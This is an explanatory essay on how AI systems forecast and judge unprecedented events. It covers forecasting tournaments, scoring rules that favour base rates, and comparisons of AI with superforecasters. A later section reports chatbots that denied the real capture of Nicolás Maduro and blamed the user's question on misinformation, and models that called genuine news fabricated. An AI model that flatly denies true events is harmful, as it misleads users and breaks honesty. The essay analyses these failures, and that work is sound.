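In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Erich Fischer, who worked on the study of records, called its results a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The newer ensembles weaken the argument for keeping physics-based models because they forecast record heat better. But according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), AI models still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and, in most cases, for the estimate of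 current weather from which each forecast starts.

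## Forecasts of events without precedent

An AI weather model can learn about a record storm over Dubai from similar storms elsewhere. Forecasters of politics and technology often have no such similar cases. Nobody in 2022 could look up how often machines win gold medals in mathematics, because no machine had ever won one. In such cases forecasters tend to assume that the world will keep changing at about the same pace. They are usually right, but they do badly when something unprecedented happens.

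Human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, though they have also overestimated other new technologies. AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and there is little evidence that they generally stay too close to base rates.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

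| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, so the Olympiad result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four misses look much worse, because if the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. But rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

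The experts gave every one of these outcomes a higher probability, although both groups could read much the same public research. This suggests that the superforecasters neglected some evidence. The results for climate technology weaken that conclusion. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

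Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

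A forecast based on the past can still predict something new. The "no change" rule predicts that the current level will continue, while extrapolation predicts that the recent rate of change will continue. If a test score has risen every year, extrapolation predicts a new record.

The tournament also tested whether forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions correlated with their views about human extinction and other long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good record on short-term questions is little help in deciding whose forecasts of unprecedented events to trust.

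### Forecasts of AI since then

Forecasters in an earlier contest had made a similar mixture of errors. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Overall, Prieto found no bias in either direction. Some of the measures, such as the speed of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, had little to do with AI. The contest therefore suggests that people underestimate what AI can do on well-defined tests, but not necessarily every change connected with AI.

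Forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics again in 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's model Claude.

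The 5% forecast was more than double the base rate, even though it was for a solution by AI alone. By the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 26 years, which is roughly 4% a year, or 2% for the half-year that remained. With hindsight the forecasters should have gone higher, but a single event with a 5% forecast can't show that they misread the evidence. Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which would be harder to attribute to bad luck, though he adds that some experts see no problem to explain.

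In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models were not particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this was clearly no longer true, because models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. He had not given a probability for his earlier view, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

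### How scores can favour the base rate

Developers choose between versions of a forecasting system by their scores, so a score that gives little credit for insight can leave them with a system that stays near the base rate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how this can happen. Two common scores are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

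p is the forecast probability of an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better for both. Researchers also measure calibration.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question for each one about whether he will become pope. An uninformed forecaster gives everyone 1%. An informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the other 95, and one of the favourites wins.

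| Measure | Uninformed forecaster | Informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Perfect: 1% forecast, 1% elected | Worse: 10% forecast for the favourites, 20% elected |
| Brier scores, summed | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Log losses, summed | 5.6 | 3.2 |

The uninformed forecaster's Brier scores add up to 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99. The informed forecaster's add up to 0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005² = 0.85. Most of the log loss comes from the winner, at −ln(0.01) = 4.6 for the uninformed forecaster and −ln(0.1) = 2.3 for the informed one. The other 99 cardinals add 1.0 and 0.9, respectively.

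Calibration favours the uninformed forecaster because only one cardinal can win. If the informed forecaster gives each of five favourites a 10% chance, the success rate among them in a single conclave is either 0% or 20%, so her forecast looks wrong whatever the outcome. Over many conclaves, she would be well calibrated if one of her favourites won about half the time. The uninformed forecaster, who gives every cardinal the same chance, is perfectly calibrated in every conclave without knowing anything about the candidates.

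Both scores favour the informed forecaster, but her insight lowers the total Brier score by 14% and the total log loss by 43%. Her average Brier score over the 100 questions improves by only 0.0014, which would be hard to notice on a benchmark with many other questions.

The example assumes that the winner is one of the informed forecaster's five favourites. If an outsider wins, her total Brier score is 1.04 and her total log loss is 6.3, both worse than the uninformed forecaster's. She does better in the long run only if her favourites include the winner in at least 28% of conclaves under the Brier score, or 22% under log loss. Five names drawn at random would include the winner only 5% of the time, so naming favourites without information would not improve either score in the long run.

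### Rare events and coin flips

Rare events have little influence on an average Brier score. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b × (1 − b). This is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so perfect foresight about the rare event would improve the score by only 0.0475.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A specialist in rare events who predicts those events perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin flips, gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A specialist in coin flips who lowers the score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, but knows nothing about the rare events, averages about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so a developer who chose by Brier score would pick the coin-flip specialist.

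The two specialists would score almost the same on log loss. If the coin-flip specialist reached 0.15 with calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, her average log loss over all 100 questions would be 0.34, against 0.35 for the specialist in rare events.

The Olympiad forecasts show how much a rare event can affect forecasters' scores when it happens. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached it, so the superforecasters had a log loss of 3.8 and the experts 2.5, a gap of 1.3 in the experts' favor. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have done better by only 0.07. A few surprising successes can therefore determine which group scores better over many questions.

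The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, so they reward honest forecasts on each question. The bias towards the base rate arises when developers select systems by average score, because systems can improve that average much more on uncertain questions than on questions about rare events.

Mistakes in recording the answers can also make extreme forecasts score badly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1%, but the benchmark records the wrong answer 2% of the time. The forecast with the best expected score is then 2.1%. A forecaster who correctly said 0.1% would score worse on average, especially under log loss.

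Contests can also encourage overconfidence. An honest forecaster predicting 2025 American politics before the 2024 presidential election would average over both possible winners. A gambler could instead treat one candidate's victory as certain and answer every related question accordingly. She would be badly wrong half the time and could top the ranking the other half. The leader of a large contest may therefore be overconfident and lucky. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing systems over several separate periods.

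### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions come from series such as share prices and temperatures, and its market questions come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model in one early round. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had described a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had reached that level by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above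 the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer ones. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. The objection is reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in the result.

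Information from after the forecast date can also leak into tests on past events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" with results restricted to dates before December 2018. The search engine prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that leaks or chance might still explain AI's claimed parity with superforecasters.

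Metaculus runs a cleaner test. Its bots forecast events that have not happened yet, and they cannot see the answers of the site's professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals in each season, where zero means equal accuracy:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
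| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots almost closed the gap with the professionals in 2026, and the difference in the latest season was far from statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The best AI systems and the best people probably now forecast ordinary questions about equally well.

In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 2026 had done worse than the prediction market prices they started from. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found none that had reliably done better. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest, so human forecasters shared this weakness with AI.

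### Three ways to play safe

An AI forecaster that avoids bold predictions may be staying close to the base rate, to 50% or to the market price. Suppose an event has a base rate of 1% but good evidence now supports a forecast of 30%. A model that stays near the base rate will underrate the event, while one that always moves its answers towards 50% will overrate it, along with many rare events that won't happen. A model that copies the market will be right only if the traders have understood the evidence.

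Copying is the easiest of these to detect. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices shown to it. The company also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the AI had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Forecasters who follow the market can overreact as well as miss something new. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted sharply towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. In September 2025 they were bolder than the market, keeping their forecast of an interest-rate cut at 100% while traders stayed in the low 90s. Good Judgment chose these examples to show its forecasters in a good light, but they illustrate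 that neither caution nor boldness is always better.

Without market prices or a search tool, language models add little to a base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. On events after the models' training, a forecaster who used the overall share of "yes" answers as the probability for every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.216. Four versions of Claude improved on this by 0.024 to 0.033, and their hedged predictions resembled one another. A model that knows nothing new about an event should stay close to the base rate, so these results are not evidence of excessive caution.

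Forecasts improve when models can look for news. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 past events on several dates as each event unfolded, searching only articles from before each date. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.670 early in an event's course to 0.606 towards its end. (Many questions had several possible answers, so these scores are higher than on yes-or-no questions.) Without research tools, the scores barely changed. The largest gains came when the models recorded more new evidence, so they were not simply holding on to their initial beliefs. Even the best model did worse than the market, scoring 0.546 against 0.498. The models may have changed their minds too little, missed evidence or misjudged its strength, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

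### When the status quo helped or hurt

Metaculus has published short reviews of questions on which bots and professionals differed most. Three that the bots won appear in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*:

| Question | Professionals | Bots | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would China's youth unemployment exceed 18% in August 2024? | 6% | 62% | Yes |
| Would Elon Musk attend the 2025 Super Bowl? | 78% | 20% | No |
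| Would a Metaculus bot finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025? | 0.7% | 81% | Yes |

On unemployment, the professionals were misled by past patterns and expected the usual seasonal fall after a sharp rise in July, while the bots thought the high rate might last. On the Super Bowl, the bots gave more weight to the status quo, while the professionals relied on Musk's attendance in the two previous years and his association with Donald Trump. Caution helped the bots here, though the professionals were also relying on a past pattern, drawn from a different reference class.

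The bots succeeded on the last question for a different reason, perhaps only because they had missed evidence against their answer. Two Metaculus bots were ranked 277th and 299th at the time, and the professionals put too much weight on those rankings. The bots making the forecast failed to find the rankings and relied on AI's general progress instead.

Metaculus picked these questions for their large differences, and the bots succeeded on all three. The questions show that relying on the status quo can help or hurt, but not how often it does either.

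Any lean towards the status quo may also come from the prompt. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus reminds the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. The prompt appears in Metaculus's report on its spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus could measure the effect of that sentence by running the same models on the same questions without it.

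### Experiments with base-rate prompts

If models already relied too much on base rates, telling them to start from a base rate should make their forecasts worse. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions, using four models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B).

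Researchers asked models how often similar events had happened and told them to adjust that figure for the case at hand. In a simple comparison with a plain request for a forecast, this prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.016, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur lowered it by 0.019. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, the gains were smaller and no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, which combined several prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, again no prompt reliably helped.

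A prompt that asked for Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts clearly worse, raising the Brier score by 0.025 to 0.030. It also increased their average distance from 50%, from 13 to 20 percentage points. Prompting these models to use Bayes' rule did not help them estimate how strong the evidence was.

The small gains from base-rate prompts may not reflect better reasoning. The prompt about past events lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%. If the answer to most of the questions was "no", any prompt that lowered the forecasts would have tended to improve the score. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pratt and colleagues, which found that the apparent accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 came from a tendency to say "no" that suited questions with low base rates.

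These experiments provide no evidence that the models relied too much on base rates in general. They provide little evidence about exceptional events, because a prompt could improve forecasts on average while making a few forecasts of such events worse.

### A forecast that left the base rate behind

Murphy's own system searches the web in steps. After each step, it records a probability, the evidence on both sides and the questions it still has to answer. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed, and one test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025.

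In one run, the system's forecast started at 50% and fell to 5% after an initial search, on the grounds that attempts at renaming usually fail. It rose to 65% after the system found the president's order and a report that Google Maps had changed its label, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 35 for the new evidence. The forecast ended at 28% after the system found that WorldAtlas used fixed images that might take years to update. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

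In this run, an AI forecaster abandoned a low base rate when it found specific evidence, then moved back toward it when it found more. In four other runs on the same question, the forecaster missed the point about the fixed images, which is why Murphy's system averages five runs. In a separate test without market prices, removing the running record of beliefs lowered accuracy by about as much as using a weaker model.

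Giving a model base rates can make its forecasts worse. Murphy calculated how often each type of dataset question had the answer "yes" and gave these rates to a model that could not search. On Murphy's scale, where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50, the model's score on dataset questions fell from 59.8 to 51.9. It would have scored 58.3 by simply submitting the base rates as its forecasts. The same information made almost no difference to the full system, which could search for better evidence about each question.

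### Calibrating extreme forecasts

After a system has made its forecasts, developers often correct them with a formula fitted to past results. A common method, Platt scaling, first converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then calculates

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b

If a model has been overconfident, a will be below 1 and pull its forecasts towards the middle. For example, with a = 0.7 and b = 0, a 1% forecast becomes 3.9% and a 99% forecast becomes 96.1%.

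A single correction for every question can do harm where extreme forecasts are right. ForecastBench includes questions about whether scientists will have developed a vaccine for a particular disease by a certain date, and the answer has almost always been "no". Raising 1% to 3.9% would make those forecasts worse. Murphy therefore used hierarchical calibration, which adds an offset for each source of questions:

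corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b + offset for the source

In the example, an offset of −1.4 would bring the corrected forecast back to about 1%. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so that a source with few past questions does not get an extreme correction by chance.

Murphy tested both methods after giving the models market prices and base rates:

| Forecaster | No correction | One correction for all questions | Offset for each source |
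|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 65.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Full system with search | 73.4 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The offsets clearly helped the model without search, but neither correction made a statistically significant difference to the full system. Without market prices or base rates, that system did slightly worse with the offsets (69.3) than with the single correction (69.4).

Hierarchical calibration protects extreme forecasts that match the record of their class, but it could distort the forecast for a genuine outlier. Suppose scientists are about to finish one of these vaccines, and good evidence leads the system to forecast 60%. With the figures above, the single correction would give 57%, but the offset of −1.4 would reduce the forecast to 25%. If the original forecast already accounted for how rarely such vaccines succeed, the offset would count the base rate twice.

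Sources can also be poor reference classes. Among the Wikipedia questions, Murphy reports a "yes" rate of 0% for vaccines and 99% for swimming world records, so one offset cannot suit both. A separate offset for each type of question would fit better, but would leave fewer past cases for estimating each one.

### Unlikely and distant events

The hardest cases for an AI forecaster may be events that tournaments rarely ask about. In July 2026, Alexander tested two commercial AI forecasters on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The system that gave 7% cited 50 years of failure to develop a cold vaccine and the many steps that would all have to succeed.

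The agreement is only partly reassuring, because forecasters who use the same base rate can all be wrong together. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. The systems gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He suspected that they were not good at such questions, but acknowledged that he had a reason to resist the answer, since people who share his views were working for such a treaty.

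Nobody can check these forecasts soon, but researchers could already test how AI systems treat unlikely events by collecting their low forecasts from many tournaments. Suppose a system gave 2% to each of 100 independent events in one tournament. Even if its forecasts were right, four or more of the events would happen about 14% of the time, so four occurrences would not show that the true rate was 4%. With 1,000 such forecasts, researchers would expect 20 events to happen if the system was right and 40 if the true rate was 4%, and chance would rarely explain a difference that large. They would need to count questions about AI separately, because an error confined to one field could go unnoticed in the total.

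## Chatbots that denied a true news event

On 3 January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, some chatbots told users that the capture had not happened. Judging whether an event has happened is easier than forecasting it, because a judge only has to find and assess the news reports. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance to an event that later happened may have read the evidence correctly. The chatbots had good reason to doubt such a startling claim, but not to deny it outright when a web search could have settled the question.

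### What the chatbots answered

Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search engine Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the question to confusion, perhaps caused by "sensational headlines" or "social media misinformation". Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise. Claude first said that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and corrected itself. Gemini reported the capture.

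Some scepticism was reasonable that morning. President Trump had announced the capture, but his administration had released no official images of Maduro in custody, and EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral photographs of him under guard were fake. PolitiFact also found signs of AI generation in pictures and videos of the aftermath. But people fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones, so the fakes were weak evidence against the capture.

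### Why two chatbots got it wrong

One explanation is the training cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gives September 2024 as the cutoff for the version of ChatGPT that WIRED used. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* gives a similar explanation, that language models on their own lack information about recent events. The cutoff explains why ChatGPT had no information about the event, but not why it denied the event, because Claude had no information about it either and began by saying so.

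When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center inferred that ChatGPT had not searched the first time. Marcus, who got a correct answer a couple of hours after WIRED's test, suspected instead that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Inconsistent searching fits the evidence better, because in a separate test that Republic World (2026) published on 5 January, ChatGPT still called the event fictitious until the user corrected it. Neither explanation is certain, since OpenAI does not disclose how ChatGPT decides when to search.

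A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this means that something about the wording or context led the system to spend less computing power on the answer, which could then be based on old information. If the startling wording triggered the flag, the system reduced its checking on the kind of question that needs it most.

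The failure to search and the fraud flag were product faults. Both companies advertise up-to-date answers from the web, and the Tow Center reasonably calls the failure to provide them a "product defect", whereas WIRED had called it "expected behavior". The flat denial was an error of judgment called anchoring, or staying too close to a starting estimate. ChatGPT treated a low prior probability as if it were a finding that the event had not happened. Claude's first reply shows that a model could do better even before searching.

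The two kinds of fault may also be connected. If a system is less likely to search when a question sounds implausible, its prior can keep it from finding the evidence that would correct its answer.

### What a model can conclude without searching

Suppose a model would have given the capture a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening between its cutoff and the day of the question, and that people are 100 times more likely to ask why it happened if it did. When someone asks, the probability that it happened is about 9%, as in the earlier example, so doubt is the right response.

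Out of 1,000 startling premises with that probability, about 91 would be true. A model that denied all of them would be right 909 times, but it would tell 91 people that a real event had not happened. If it instead said "I have no record of this", it would make no false statements.

The two replies differ because a missing record is evidence only if the model would have had a record of a true event. If someone claims that the United States captured a president in 2015, the lack of any record is nearly conclusive evidence that the claim is false, since the model's training data would contain many reports of such an event. For anything after the training cutoff, the model would have no record whether or not the event happened. The missing record then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's estimate.

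If searches find reliable reports for 95% of true events and seemingly reliable ones for 0.5% of false claims, finding such a report raises the probability that the event happened from 9% to 95%. Finding none lowers it to 0.5%, which justifies something close to a denial. Believing the search result every time would lead to about 9 errors in the 1,000 cases, instead of 91.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7 to avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after its cutoff, because it could not verify them without the search tool. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" such claims. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off. The rule is a little blunt because it treats a plausible election result and an alien landing the same way.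 A more informative reply would add how likely the event had seemed at the cutoff.

A chatbot can be wrong when it says it has no record of an event. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that denied having information about any events from November 2023 onwards, but gave information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month after a prompt hinted at a later cutoff. Models can also claim knowledge they lack. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on dated facts fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed knowledge of the next seven quarters. For GPT-4o, the gap was only one quarter.

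Models also differ in how often they decline to answer when they lack information. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events they could not have predicted. When the events came after their apparent knowledge cutoffs, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B only 13%.

### Deciding when to search

Several studies have since measured how often AI systems search when they need to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on more than 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the news questions (20%) and got 38 of them right. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it did not search, it answered that it lacked enough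 information, which was honest but unhelpful because it had a search tool.

More than half of the news questions contained a clue about timing, such as a year or the word "recent", and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did better on these. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1 on whether they acted on gaps in their knowledge. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. WIRED's question had no date or word like "latest", which may have made a search less likely. But most of the news questions were about unremarkable facts, such as a fall in the price of a precious metal, so the study does not show whether a startling premise discourages searching.

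Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. An AI judge then rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5, both with search and with search turned off:

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
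| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but searching slightly lowered its accuracy score while making its answers more complete. Much of the difference in searching came from the models rather than the companies' instructions. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made.

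Searching takes time and computing, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the point where it stops being worthwhile depends on the use. A casual chat justifies less searching than a medical diagnosis. But an average over everyday prompts is weak evidence about a question like WIRED's, where a single search could have reversed the answer. Searching is most worthwhile when the answer depends on events after the model's training cutoff and a mistake would badly mislead the user.

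### Models that misjudge the date

A model has to recognise that time has passed since its training to know that a missing record proves nothing. Some models do this poorly. Before the release of Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested it without an internet connection and told it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that he showed it news articles and images from that year, and the model called them fabricated. It accepted the date only after it could look up live information, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case where the model treated the date in its instructions as an imagined future.

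A user can fabricate articles, so a model without search is right not to accept them as proof. But Gemini 3 was wrong to start with a prior that made 2025 unlikely. People use a model almost entirely after its training data ends, often for a year or more, so the base rate strongly favours a date later than the cutoff.

Telling a model the date may correct only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as current, both by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2025 there" to see at which year the verb changed from past to present or future tense. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the direct answer as intended in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. The models were fairly small, and nobody has shown that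 the year implied by a model's verbs affects how it judges news. If it does, a model could state the right date and still treat having no record of an event as proof that the event didn't happen.

Outdated answers are also common outside the laboratory. EBU (2025), a study by European public broadcasters of about 3,000 chatbot responses, found major accuracy problems in 20%, including invented details and outdated information. RNZ (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as pope after his death. The chatbots had probably failed to check the news rather than judged it implausible, because a change of pope is an ordinary event.

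### Surprising claims that are true

A model that does check may still treat a strange event as impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. The models relied on how typical an event was and how closely the words were related, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. The study tested the probabilities that models give to sentences, so its findings may not apply to a chatbot that reasons before answering.

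A model may also judge startling news by the wrong reference class. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes' rated a claim true or mostly true. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so these figures are not the base rate for everything people ask about the news. A model that learned from fact-checks that surprising political claims are usually false could apply that lesson too widely. Nobody has tested whether this happened with Maduro, but both ChatGPT and Perplexity suggested that the question came from misinformation.

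*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. In the study, a model judged 800 invented claims about eight events after its cutoff and stated the basis for each verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for 55–63% of the claims on subjects such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, but for only 17% of those on the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, which conspiracy theorists had discussed for years. Relying on general knowledge about a subject was useful here because all 800 claims were false, but it could also lead a model to dismiss a true report about a subject that attracts conspiracy theories.

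### The risk of believing too much

Making chatbots more likely to accept startling claims would help hoaxers. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics in 2024, but a year later answered every question in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard (2025) found that the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35% over the same period. It was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These rates apply to false claims that NewsGuard selected, not to ordinary questions.

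Searching can expose a model to hoaxes. An audit by NewsGuard (2025) found that false claims about breaking news often spread before reliable reports appeared. If searches returned seemingly reliable reports for 10% of false claims instead of 0.5%, a successful search in the example above would raise the probability to only 49%. A model therefore has to assess who is reporting an event as well as how many pages mention it. This was easy for the capture of Maduro, because the president had announced it and, as Marcus notes, major news organisations had already reported it.

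Even strong models do badly when their sources are deceptive. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised at least 95% of false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence, but between 25% and 63%, depending on the difficulty, after five rounds of fabricated evidence. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content even after the charity had published corrections.

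More encouragingly, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions based on false narratives to chatbots and search engines, and concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

That question has the same form as WIRED's, but its premise is false. A chatbot could pass WIRED's test by accepting every premise, or NPR's by denying every startling one, but it would then fail the other test. A fair test would mix true and false premises that sound equally startling and count both kinds of error, with search on and off. Researchers have seldom done this even with people. According to *Fact-check?*, studies of misinformation often include true claims only as filler.

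## How much weight individual evidence should get

A chatbot that doubts a news event can search for reports of it, but most AI judges can't check a case so directly. They must decide how far the evidence about one case should move their estimate from the record of similar cases. They can use the basic shrinkage formula for this only if they already know which class the case belongs to, how common exceptional cases are in that class, and how often extreme evidence comes from error.

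### Choosing the reference class

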